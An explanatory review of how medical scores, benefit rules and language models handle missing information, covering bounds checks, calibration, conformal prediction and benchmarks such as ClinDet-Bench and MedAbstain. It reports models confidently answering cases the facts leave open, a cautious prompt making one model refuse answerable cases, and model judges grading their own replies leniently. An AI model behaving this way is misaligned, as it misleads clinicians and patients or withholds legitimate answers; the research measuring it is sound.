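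People apply the same convention by hand. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, a study of chest pain in urgent primary care, scored the "history" item from patient records and treated a high-risk symptom as absent if the doctor had not mentioned it. *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis*, a study of intensive-care patients, scored unmeasured items as zero. Bilirubin, a measure of liver function, was available for only 63.4% of patients, and the researchers acknowledge that their scores probably understate how ill the patients were.

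Whether a missing value can reasonably be treated as normal depends on why it is missing. APACHE II, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, counts missing values as normal. Rashan, Püttmann and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model*, kept that convention for 74 Dutch units, where they presumed clinicians had left out values they considered normal. For 186 units in Africa and Asia, where a missing value might mean that the unit could not afford the test, they estimated the values by multiple imputation instead. Counting missing values as normal everywhere could have made some of the sickest patients in poorer hospitals look healthier than they were. The score would then have predicted too few deaths, and those hospitals' results would have looked worse, because researchers judge hospitals by comparing actual deaths with predicted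 deaths.

The convention can work well for predictions about large groups. Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, studied 29,820 admissions to four Swedish intensive-care units. First-day data for scoring the liver were missing in 27.7% of admissions. Counting missing first-day values as normal, and carrying the last value forward on later days, predicted deaths within 30 days better than multiple imputation did. This would make sense if Swedish doctors skip a liver test mainly when they have no reason to worry about the liver.

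Helleberg and colleagues' result does not make the convention safe for deciding about one patient. They measured how well the score ranked patients by risk, and a ranking can be accurate overall despite many individual errors. Even then, a patient having a heart attack could be sent home because nobody recorded a troponin result.

### Real case reports

Vera Zúñiga also applied the bounds check to 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench, a standard test of how well language models calculate medical scores. The benchmark's own answers follow the missing-equals-normal convention. Only 52% of the reports contained enough information to determine the category:

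| Calculator | Reports | Category determinable | Category correct if missing findings count as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERC | 124 | 90% | 94% |
| Cockcroft-Gault | 125 | 88% | 71% |
| CURB-65 | 85 | 49% | 82% |
| Wells | 125 | 19% | 81% |
| HEART | 125 | 13% | 22% |
| All | 584 | 52% | 69% |

The form of the rule explains some of these differences. PERC rules out a blood clot only if the patient meets all eight criteria, so failing one, for example because of a recent operation, settles the result even if other items are missing. HEART and Wells add up several items, including a doctor's judgement of how suspicious the pain is (HEART) or whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis (Wells). Case reports probably don't often include these judgements in the form the score needs.

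The 13% for HEART is shaky, because the share was 60% in a separate set of 20 HEART reports from the same benchmark. The check also depends on the model's reading of the report, and in 7% of all 584 reports the correct category lay outside the calculated range, mostly because of reading errors. Published case reports aren't typical medical records either, since they focus on what made the case unusual. Still, the results show that a model can score well on this benchmark by confidently answering questions that the text leaves open.

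The low figure for Cockcroft-Gault in the last column has another cause, a disagreement about the rule itself. Even with all the inputs, Vera Zúñiga's code reproduced only 51% of the benchmark's answers for this calculator, because the benchmark sometimes replaces the patient's actual weight with an ideal or adjusted one. HEART is similarly ambiguous. Vera Zúñiga gives 2 points for troponin above three times the normal limit, while Pommier and colleagues give 2 points for troponin above twice the limit. Somebody has to decide exactly what the rule is before a program can check whether it is settled.

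### An income limit

The check works in the same way for benefits. Suppose a household can get a heating grant if its income is at most £2,000 a month *and* its savings are at most £10,000:

| Recorded | Missing | What is still possible | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant earns £2,150 | Partner's income, savings | Income of £2,150 or more | Refuse |
| Claimant earns £1,100, savings of £12,000 | Partner's income | Savings are over the limit regardless | Refuse |
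| Claimant earns £700, savings of £3,000, partner's payslip for a three-digit sum ending in 50 | First digit of the partner's pay | Income of £850 to £1,650 | Award |
| Claimant earns £1,100, savings of £3,000 | Partner's income | Income of £1,100 or more | Not determinable; ask |

In the third case, the system doesn't need to guess the smudged digit because even a 9 would leave the household under the limit. In the first two, asking for the missing facts would only delay the refusal. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) presents BeNYfits, a benchmark in which AI agents must decide whether someone qualifies under the eligibility rules of real programmes, using as few questions as possible. In one example, the applicant has already said that they were once in foster care, so the agent can skip a question whose answer is now irrelevant.

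In the heating-grant example, one recorded fact can be enough to refuse the grant, while awarding it usually takes a nearly complete file. This is because a claimant must meet both conditions, and incomes can't fall below zero but have no obvious upper limit. A system that used the check to speed up its work would send quick refusals to some people and more letters to those who probably qualify. An office could reduce this imbalance by getting an upper limit from another source, such as the tax authority's record of the partner's earnings.

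Quick refusals are also safe only if the program contains the whole rule. If the real rule ignores part of a carer's earnings, a claimant with £2,150 might still qualify, so a record that omits whether the claimant is a carer would not settle the decision.

The higher-risk fallback is also harder to apply here because people can disagree about which direction is "safe". Treating the partner's missing income as zero gives the household the grant, but it may have to repay the money later. Assuming a high income protects public funds but may leave a family without heating. Doctors roughly agree that missing a heart attack is worse than ordering an unnecessary test. For a benefit, somebody with the authority to decide which error is worse has to do so, and a programmer should not settle it by choosing a default value.

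### Where there is no explicit rule

A program can calculate the bounds only if it has a full list of the relevant facts, the values each can take, and a rule that turns them into a decision. Many decisions have none of these. A doctor deciding whether a patient is well enough to go home, or an official deciding whether a refusal would cause exceptional hardship, may weigh facts that nobody listed in advance. Watanabe and colleagues limit their benchmark to scores with defined items and thresholds, and leave open whether the idea extends to diagnosis.

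A statistical model has a list of inputs, so a program can try every possible value for each missing one. Zaffalon and Miranda (2014), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, show how this works in a small model that estimates the probability of lung cancer from seven yes-or-no facts. If only two of the facts are known, the other five can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. The program calculates the probability for each combination and reports the lowest and the highest. If both are on the same side of the threshold for further tests, the known facts are enough to settle the decision.

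Gaps in the training data raise a similar problem, because filling them in differently would produce a different model. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (2020) calls a prediction "certain" only if every possible way of filling the gaps produces a model that makes the same prediction.

When many inputs are missing, the lowest and highest possible results tend to be far apart. If even one improbable combination of the missing facts would push the result over the threshold, the case is not determinable. This happens even with simple scores. When Vera Zúñiga removed 10% of the inputs at random, 25% of the cases were not determinable. The share rose to 61% with 30% of the inputs missing and to 82% with half missing. At that point, a system that answered only determinable cases would need to ask questions about four patients in five.

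Zaffalon and Miranda call this approach the most pessimistic one, and warn that its conclusions can be "much too weak". The most optimistic approach is to assume that the facts are missing at random and ignore the gaps. They propose combining the two. If the designers know that three of the five facts are missing for harmless reasons, the model can use its ordinary probabilities for those three and consider every possibility only for the other two. That leaves 4 combinations instead of 32, or fewer if some cannot occur together. The method's reliability depends on how well the designers know why the facts are missing.

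Another possibility is to ask how *likely* the decision is to change. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, define this for a decision *d* that a system makes when its probability reaches a threshold *T*. If *e* is the known evidence and *h* is one possible set of values for the missing facts, then

same-decision probability = sum of P(*h* | *e*) over every *h* for which P(*d* | *e*, *h*) ≥ *T*

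A result of 100% means that the decision is determinable, at least according to the model. Lower values show how fragile it is.

For the patient with 2 points and no troponin result, only a level of more than twice the normal limit would change the category from low to moderate. Among Pommier and colleagues' patients with at least 2 points from the other items, 51 of 1,154 (4%) had such a level, so the decision has roughly a 96% chance of staying the same. The remaining 4% includes the patients the test exists to find, which is a reason for the system to ask for the result before answering. The estimate also assumes that patients without a result resemble those with one. The main advantage of the simple bounds check over these refinements is that it doesn't rely on this assumption.

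The same-decision probability can also differ sharply from a model's confidence. In two examples from Chen and colleagues, both with a threshold of 50%, a model's confidence was 77.5% in the first case and 59.9% in the second. The missing facts had a 22% chance of reversing the first decision and no chance of reversing the second.

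## Can a system's stated confidence be trusted when data are sparse?

A system's stated confidence can be right on average but far too high for people with many gaps in their records, or for people unlike those in its training data. Statistical methods can correct much of this error by giving wider ranges for people with more gaps, though the simplest methods assume the gaps are completely random. A small clinic can check a system's confidence on its own patients, but only roughly.

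### What calibration error measures

Suppose a model estimates the risk of a heart attack for 200 patients with chest pain, and gives each of them one of three values:

| Stated risk | Patients | Heart attacks | Actual rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0 points |
| 20% | 60 | 18 | 30% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 20 points |

The *calibration error* is the average difference between the stated risk and the actual rate, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

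calibration error = sum over groups of (patients in group / all patients) × |actual rate − stated risk|

In this example it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 7 percentage points. Most models give many different values, so researchers first sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.

A hospital that compared only the totals would miss this error, because the model's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel out. The model predicts 41 heart attacks, and 39 happen.

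The same thing can happen inside a single group. Suppose that 80 of the 100 patients with a stated risk of 5% have full records, and one of them has a heart attack. The other 20 have records with many gaps, and four of them have a heart attack. The actual rates are then about 1% and 20%, but the calibration error for the group is zero because five of the 100 patients had a heart attack.

### Thin records and unusual patients

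Data can be sparse in two ways. A record may contain few facts about the patient (a *thin record*), or it may be full but belong to an *unusual patient*, someone who resembles few people in the training or test data. A pregnant woman with chest pain is an unusual patient if the data come mostly from older men.

Gaps in a patient's record and gaps in the training data call for different remedies. Adding a troponin result may be enough to fix a thin record. But if the model was trained on too few pregnant women, another test on a pregnant patient may do little to make its confidence more reliable. Records from other hospitals, or a doctor who has treated such patients, would probably help more.

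Good average calibration can hide errors for patients with incomplete records and for patients who resemble few others in the data, because both groups are usually a small share of all patients. Some people belong to both groups, such as a patient whose record has a combination of gaps that hardly anyone else's has.

### Does confidence follow the evidence?

A model's confidence should rise when someone adds a decisive fact to the record, and hardly change when the new fact is irrelevant. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, tested whether this happens by giving language models the same medical case with different parts of the record. Each model answered each version ten times, and they used the share of correct answers as its actual chance of success. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave to answering now instead of seeking more information.

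One case was a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on three of the five versions of his record:

| Record contains | Correct answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

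In one case, the X-ray shows a blockage, but only the biopsy settles the diagnosis. At first the model was almost certain whatever the record contained. The researchers then trained it to match its confidence to its success rate on many versions of other cases. Afterwards its confidence rose sharply only when the record included the biopsy, but it was still 50% confident from the history alone, which is much too high.

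Good calibration doesn't guarantee this behaviour. Li and colleagues show that the average squared error of a model's confidence has two parts:

total error = error in the average confidence for each case + error in how confidence changes between versions of the case

A model could assign 60% confidence to its answers on all five versions of the boy's record, because that is its average success rate across them. If it did the same for every case, it would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence would be useless for deciding whether to wait for the biopsy.

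The training reduced the average squared error by 20–60% across four models and three sets of questions, two of them medical. Much of that improvement could be achieved with less work by rescaling the untrained models' confidence to fit known success rates; the trained models' error was 5–28% lower than the error after rescaling. But rescaling cannot change which cases get the higher confidence, so it cannot make a model give more weight to the biopsy than to the X-ray. Training only on full records also did worse than this training on every measure.

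Even after training, the link between confidence and evidence was fairly weak in the medical cases. Changes in confidence correlated with changes in success at 0.39 to 0.63, and the test sets were small (60 hospital admissions and 63 exam cases).

The third set of questions required models to combine facts from three paragraphs. For one type of question, an untrained model given only the first two paragraphs had a confidence of 71% but a success rate of 6%. Its confidence seems to have depended on how much relevant text it had. A long record with one crucial gap could mislead a model in the same way.

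A low calibration error on ordinary test questions is weak evidence that a system will be well calibrated on incomplete ones. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, now an old model, 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its calibration error was 4 percentage points, but rose to 60 when they replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". This is only loosely comparable to a gap in a record, because the questions still contained every fact and only the right answer was missing from the options.

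In another version, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept all the options and added a warning that the information might be insufficient. GPT-5's average confidence went from 81% to 80%. They had removed nothing from the questions and its accuracy stayed about the same, so there was no reason for its confidence to fall, although they count the small change as a failure.

### Ranges with a guarantee

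*Conformal prediction* is a way to put a reliable range around the predictions of almost any model. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay, with a range that contains the true figure 90% of the time. The simplest version works like this:

1. Train the model on some of the old records and set others aside, say 99 of them. These are the *calibration data*.
2. Predict the stay for each of the 99 patients and note how far off each prediction was.
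3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is three days.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus three days.

If the new patient comes from the same population, her error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with *n* calibration cases and an allowed failure rate α, the hospital takes the error in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. If the model is poor, the ranges will be wide, but they will still contain the true value at the stated rate.

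Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, proved that this guarantee survives when a program fills the gaps with estimates, whatever the reason for the gaps. But it covers only patients as a whole. Suppose 90% of patients have full records and their ranges contain the truth 94% of the time, while for the 10% with thin records the figure is 54%. Overall coverage is then

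0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 84.6% + 5.4% = 90%

The hospital has kept its promise on paper, but the ranges for patients with thin records are little better than a coin toss.

This happens because the three-day margin is based mostly on patients with full records, whose stays are easier to predict. Some versions of the method let the margin vary between patients, but Zaffran and colleagues found that it still varied too little with the number of gaps in the record.

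### Hiding the same fields

Their solution is to hide the same fields in the calibration patients' records that are missing from the new patient's. If she has no troponin or blood-gas result, the program hides both results in the calibration records, fills them in as it would for her, and measures the errors again. These errors come from predictions made without the two tests, so the margin is usually wider. For a patient with different gaps, the program repeats the process with different fields hidden.

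Some calibration records will have other gaps, such as a missing potassium result. The strict version of the method leaves these records out, so it can run short of cases. A 90% range needs at least nine records, because with eight the ranking rule above uses the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist. The *nested* version keeps every record. When it uses a record without potassium, it temporarily hides the new patient's potassium as well, which makes her range wider than necessary.

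Kong, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, compared these methods on simulated data with five facts per person, each missing 20% of the time. They aimed for 90% coverage:

| Facts missing | Ordinary method: coverage | Width | Strict hiding: coverage | Width | Nested hiding: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 5.6 | 90% | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 90% | 5.6 | 91% | 5.5 | 9.6 |
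| 2 | 83% | 5.6 | 89% | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 75% | 5.6 | 89% | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 65% | 5.6 | 90% | 10.1 | 19.9 |

The ordinary method gives everyone a range of nearly the same width, which is too narrow for people with many gaps in their records and wider than necessary for people with none. Strict hiding nearly doubles the width for people with four missing facts and reduces it by about a fifth for people with full records. The nested version covers at least 99% of people in every row, but its ranges are roughly twice as wide as the strict version's.

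A wide range may be too vague to act on, but it misleads less than a narrow one that is wrong a third of the time. Its width can also show which gap matters. When Kong and colleagues predicted foreign investment in Chinese provinces, their own version of the method gave ranges with an average width of 3.0 when no data were missing. The average rose to 5.5 without the figure for foreign capital already in use, but only to 3.2 without the figure for court income. A system could use such differences to decide which missing fact to ask for, a topic covered in a later section.

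### When the gaps have a cause

Hiding a troponin result imitates a gap that arose by chance, so Zaffran and colleagues prove their guarantee for each pattern of gaps only if the data are missing completely at random. They also assume that the gaps carry no extra information about the outcome once all the facts, including the missing ones, are known. Informative missingness breaks the first assumption, as when patients go untested because they look well. They differ from the patients whose results the program hides, so the margin may be wrong for the untested patients.

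The method can still help in practice. Zaffran and colleagues predicted platelet counts, which help show who will need a transfusion, for 28,855 severely injured patients with real gaps in their records. Hiding fields brought coverage closer to 90% for each pattern of missing fields they examined, and made the ranges narrower on average. But they left out seven patterns with too few patients to check, so the test did not cover patients with the rarest gaps.

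Three later methods try to relax the assumption. Kong and colleagues give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patient. They assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, the outcome does not depend on whether the remaining facts are missing, and they present this as a milder assumption. It would also fail if a doctor skipped a troponin test because of an impression that was never recorded. Their proofs for each pattern of missing facts still require the gaps to be completely random, though coverage stayed at about 90% in simulations where the chance of a gap depended on the missing value.

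Fan, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, drop the assumption. Their program fills every gap in the calibration records, then hides the fields that the new patient lacks. A second model learns to distinguish these altered records from real records with the same gaps, and the program gives more weight to altered records that look more like the real ones. The guarantee then holds whatever the reason data are missing, provided the weights are right.

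In practice the program has to estimate the weights, and coverage can fall below the target. In a simulation with 100 facts per person, the weighted ranges covered about 88% of people instead of 90%. A variant that picks calibration records at random in proportion to the weights covered 91%. With ten facts per person, both methods gave ranges about 30% narrower on average than the nested method's. In the same simulation, simple imputation followed by ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.6% of people overall, but only 61.8% of those with the worst-covered pattern of gaps.

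*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper by much the same team, avoids imputation by using decision trees, which can handle missing values directly. The method adjusts the margin according to which fields are missing. One version has an exact guarantee for everyone who lacks a particular fact, such as all patients without a troponin result. Another has an exact guarantee for each full pattern of gaps that appears in the calibration data, and an approximate one for other patterns. These guarantees don't depend on why the data are missing, but they require new patients to come from the same population as the calibration data, with gaps that arise in the same way.

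A test of the approximate version used intensive-care stays, with 300 facts per patient and 1,000 calibration cases. Coverage was good for most patterns of missing data. The patterns with coverage below 85% appeared fewer than two times on average in the calibration data. So even a method built for sparse records works less well for patients whose records have unusual gaps.

### Telling a language model what is missing

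Language models can state a probability without any training on local records, so a clinic might use one as is. The clinic would then have to decide whether to tell the model about gaps in a patient's record. *Mind the data gap* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) tested the effect of doing so with ten models and 5,000 patients from each of two hospitals, one in Boston and one in New York. The models used recent laboratory results to estimate three probabilities two days after each patient's admission: that the patient would stay more than seven days, die in hospital, or return within 30 days of discharge.

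The researchers wrote each prompt in four ways. They either left missing tests out or listed them as "not measured during observation window", and either did or didn't tell the model to reason about why tests might be missing. A simple statistical model trained on the same patients predicted better when its inputs included which tests were missing, so the gaps did contain useful information.

Some language models can explain what a missing test may mean. GPT-OSS 20B reasoned that because a 42-year-old patient had no lactate result, the doctors probably did not suspect severe sepsis or shock. That inference is sensible if doctors rarely order lactate tests for patients who seem stable and the hospital had not run out of kits.

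Better explanations did not reliably produce better probabilities. Mentioning the gaps in the prompt, in any of the three ways, improved GPT-OSS 20B's estimates of long stays but worsened its estimates of deaths. Qwen 3 14B did about as well as GPT-OSS 20B when the prompt didn't mention the gaps, but its calibration error rose by more than 50% when it was instructed to reason about them.

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to benefit from information about gaps and that smaller ones can suffer. Their evidence is weak, because no effect of model size was statistically significant at either hospital when they analysed all the models together. The clearest effect on calibration was that telling models to reason about gaps significantly worsened it for predicted deaths at both hospitals. A designer therefore cannot assume that a large model will handle a list of gaps well,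 and should test the exact model and prompt on the intended task.

The instruction to reason about missing tests also made Llama 3.1 8B fail more often to give a usable probability of a long stay. Failures rose from 112 of the 5,000 Boston patients, when the prompt left out missing tests, to 613. The calibration results don't count these failures because the researchers compared the models only on patients for whom every model gave a probability.

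### What a small clinic can check

A clinic can check a model by following up patients who were given similar risks. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of a heart attack, and about one in ten of them has one. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions. The last two columns assume that a tenth of the patients have thin records.

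| Patients checked | Interval for the true rate | Patients with thin records | Interval for their true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4–21% | 5 | 0–43% (if none has a heart attack) |
| 200 | 7–15% | 20 | 3–30% |
| 1,000 | 8–12% | 100 | 6–17% |

With 50 patients, the clinic can rule out a large error but can't tell whether the true rate is 5%, 10% or 20%. With 1,000, it can be fairly sure about patients overall, but for those with thin records it is about as uncertain as a clinic with 200 patients would be overall. These counts include only patients with similar stated risks, so a clinic that sees 200 people with chest pain may have only 50 in any one risk group.

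A small clinic should be wary of quoting a calibration error. Among ten patients who each have a true risk of 10%, the observed rate will differ from 10% by about 7 percentage points on average, just by chance. If the clinic divides its patients into many small groups, even a perfect model will seem badly calibrated.

Small numbers affect conformal ranges too, because the 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of calibration cases a clinic might have. With 50 calibration cases, a particular clinic's ranges could easily cover anywhere from 81% to 97% of its future patients.

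If the clinic can follow up 200 patients, it could make better use of those follow-ups by choosing 100 patients with thin records instead of the 20 or so that a random sample would include. To get an overall figure, it would then need to weight the patients with thin records and the others by each group's share of all patients.

The clinic can also test the model by hiding fields. If it has 200 complete records with known outcomes, it can remove the troponin result from all of them, run the model again and check whether the stated risks still match the outcomes. This gives it 200 incomplete records to test instead of 20, and it can repeat the test for any other field. The result will be too optimistic if outcomes are harder to predict for patients who never had the troponin test, so the clinic should still follow up some records that were incomplete from the start.

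If the model is consistently too confident, rescaling its probabilities takes far fewer cases than training a new model. But as the boy's X-ray and biopsy showed, rescaling can't make the model's confidence depend on the right facts.

A clinic that sees three pregnant women with chest pain a year has too few cases to check the model's confidence for them on its own, and hiding fields in its records doesn't add more. It could pool its results with other clinics. Until there are enough cases, its staff should treat the model's confidence for these women as untested, even if the model is well calibrated for everyone else.

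## Do language models notice that information is missing?

Language models often fail to notice that important information is missing. In tests from 2026, many gave a definite answer when the missing facts could have changed it, and telling them to be careful helped only a little. They did much better when the instructions explained how to check for gaps, or when someone asked directly whether the information was enough and let them reason before answering.

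### A test with exact answers

ClinDet-Bench tests models on medical scores, for which a program can work out whether missing facts could change the result. Watanabe and colleagues wrote 188 short cases for 16 scores, including CHADS2. Every fact the score needs is present in 64 cases, 60 have gaps that can't change the result, and 64 have gaps that can. A model has to say whether the patient meets the score's threshold, or choose "unable to determine".

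The researchers first asked each of eight models to explain the scores, and then counted only the scores that model had explained correctly. A wrong answer should therefore reflect poor reasoning rather than ignorance of the rule. In the plain prompt, they only asked for the judgement. In the cautious prompt, they told the model to think step by step and to choose "unable to determine" if it was unsure, and claimed that the user would go to prison if the model made mistakes.

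| Model | Complete cases correct, plain prompt | Determinable cases correct, plain prompt | Determinable cases correct, cautious prompt | Undeterminable cases correct, plain prompt | Undeterminable cases correct, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 90% | 83% | 9% | 30% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 97% | 97% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 77% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 98% | 98% | 53% | 60% |
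| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 95% | 95% | 60% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 83% | 74% | 64% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 91% | 93% | 41% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 74% | 74% | 52% | 65% |

The "determinable" columns cover only cases with gaps. All the models were nearly perfect on complete cases, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem. GPT-5.2 answered almost everything, and with the plain prompt it correctly withheld an answer in only 5 of 56 undeterminable cases. An earlier version of the study, with 94 cases, found a similar range of accuracy on undeterminable cases, 11–64%.

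A doctor read the reasoning behind 245 wrong answers. In 186 of them (76%), the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing fact and answered as if it were known. Watanabe and colleagues put this share at 82% in the earlier version. Typically the model followed the missing-equals-normal convention, treating a finding that the case didn't mention as absent. In another 41 answers (17%), the model gave up because something was missing, or chose the more serious category to be safe, without checking whether the gap mattered.

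Undeterminable cases were harder when the score had more items. With step-by-step reasoning, the models got 59% of them right for scores with up to five items and 32% for longer scores. The researchers did not test doctors, but they assume that people could get every case right because the answer follows from simple arithmetic. However, a tired doctor might also overlook an item that nobody mentioned.

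### More caution or better judgement?

The cautious prompt could have helped by making the models check whether each gap mattered. They would then have declined more often when the answer couldn't be determined, and still answered when it could. But the prompt could also have made them more reluctant to answer whenever information was missing, even if the gap didn't matter, and they would then have given fewer correct answers.

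Llama 4 Maverick fits the second description. With the cautious prompt, it got 5 more of its 44 undeterminable cases right and 4 fewer of its 42 determinable ones. The prompt made it more cautious but hardly any better at telling which gaps mattered. A hospital that used such a prompt would get fewer premature answers but more needless requests for tests.

Watanabe and colleagues see this trade-off as the general pattern. Across all the models and prompts, higher accuracy on undeterminable cases tended to go with lower accuracy on determinable ones. The correlation was modest (−0.35) and could be due to chance (p = 0.097), although it was statistically significant in the earlier version. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro withheld a few more answers without getting fewer determinable cases right.

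There is better evidence that the models were not recognising the gaps. The researchers showed each model its own answers in a new session and asked whether they were correct. Keeping only the answers it approved did not improve accuracy on undeterminable cases. But accuracy rose sharply when the prompt explained how to calculate the lowest and highest possible totals and gave three worked examples from a score outside the test. With this prompt, the models got 88–98% of undeterminable cases and 89–98% of determinable ones right. GPT-5.2's accuracy on undeterminable cases rose from 9% to 96%.

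So the models can check for missing information but rarely do so unless told how. Watanabe and colleagues point out that such instructions don't help a patient or trainee who doesn't know which facts a decision needs. They are more useful to a hospital, which can write them once for everyone. But the instructions also led some models to call a few complete cases undeterminable.

### More facts, same gap

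The number of known facts does not reliably show whether they are enough. With CHADS2, an earlier stroke determines the result even if the other four items are missing, but in other cases a single missing item can leave the result undetermined.

ClinDet-Bench can't show whether models confuse an incomplete record with an undeterminable case. It creates incomplete cases by removing more and more facts, so undeterminable cases tend to contain less information, and a model could do fairly well just by judging how full the record looks. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with 120 pairs of cases. Each pair has one determinable and one undeterminable case with the same number of missing items, and the model has to identify which is which. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

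They then added one relevant fact to the undeterminable case, which still left the case undeterminable. They tested each model with its reasoning mode off and at its highest setting. In reasoning mode, a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

| Model | Errors, reasoning off | Errors after adding a fact, reasoning off | Errors, reasoning on | Errors after adding a fact, reasoning on |
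|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 53% | 2% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 53% | 13% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34% | 49% | 10% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38% | 43% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38% | 51% | 20% | 29% |

Adding the extra fact shifted every model towards the wrong case. The added length does not explain this, because an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about a drug allergy, had the opposite effect when reasoning was off. Reasoning removed most of the effect of irrelevant text, but most models still made clearly more errors when the relevant fact was added. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5's errors rose from 2 to 6, an increase too small to rule out chance.

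This is consistent with the result in the previous section, where the untrained model's confidence seemed to depend on how much relevant text it had. But the cases here were only a few lines long, and nobody has tested whether the effect is the same when a model judges one case at a time.

### Giving the model a way to abstain

Many exam-style tests force a model to pick an answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can decline to answer. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, has four versions of each multiple-choice medical question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with some key details removed, and one with both changes. They tested models including GPT-4.1 and several from the Qwen family.

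The researchers measured uncertainty with a form of conformal prediction that lists enough answers to include the correct one 90% of the time, so a longer list means more uncertainty. Adding the option to abstain made the lists longer and led to more abstentions, while removing key details had much less effect. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference, and the Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode on.

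This is a good reason to include "not enough information" among the permitted answers, but it is weaker evidence that models notice gaps. If they did, removing a key detail should have made them much less certain. Part of the increase in uncertainty may also be an artefact of the extra option, which is one more answer that could go on the list. GPT-4.1 sometimes did not follow the pattern.

Human annotators checked some of the questions with missing details and judged that the model should have abstained on 78% of them. It abstained on only 13% of those. When it abstained, it was right 71% of the time. These percentages match a sample of 49 questions in which the model abstained seven times, five of them correctly. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the model clearly failed to abstain in most of the cases where it should have.

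### What an 80% failure rate means

Mass General Brigham's April 2026 press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reported that each of 21 language models failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, before they have all the test results.

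The study behind it, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), gave the models 29 published cases in stages, starting with the patient's history and symptoms and adding findings and test results later. It counted any answer that was not fully right as a failure. Models had to select every correct option, so a model that named five of six possible diagnoses failed, as did one that named all six and added a wrong one. The paper also gives a weaker version of the headline, that failure rates for differential diagnosis "often" exceeded 80%.

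Such a rate is compatible with fairly good answers. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. The models' average accuracy over all the questions was 81–90%, on a measure that seems to give credit for partly correct answers.

Rao and colleagues found that language models did worse on differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis, which they made with complete information. The study provides little evidence on whether the models noticed what was missing. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, but the models' failure rate can't establish this, because a model that lists too many diagnoses also fails. The study also had no comparison with doctors and left optional reasoning modes off. The models ranged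 from Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

### Who judges whether a reply was cautious enough?

An open conversation has no list of options, so someone has to read each reply and decide whether it was too confident. Researchers often use another language model as the judge. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested how much the result depends on the judge. The study took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. A good reply would point out that something was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question.

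Four models replied to each conversation, and the same four then judged all 200 replies:

| Model | Its replies judged too confident by itself | Its replies judged too confident by the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 26% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 would look twice as safe if it graded its own responses. This is partly because it was the most lenient judge overall, so the difference isn't necessarily favouritism. Afrasyab estimates that about 10 percentage points of the difference remain after accounting for leniency, but with so few conversations, this could be chance.

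Two independent clinicians read 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The stricter clinician found appropriate caution in 52% and the other in 70%, while the four model judges found it in 66–84%. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other one. Even among the 31 replies that all four judges approved, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter.

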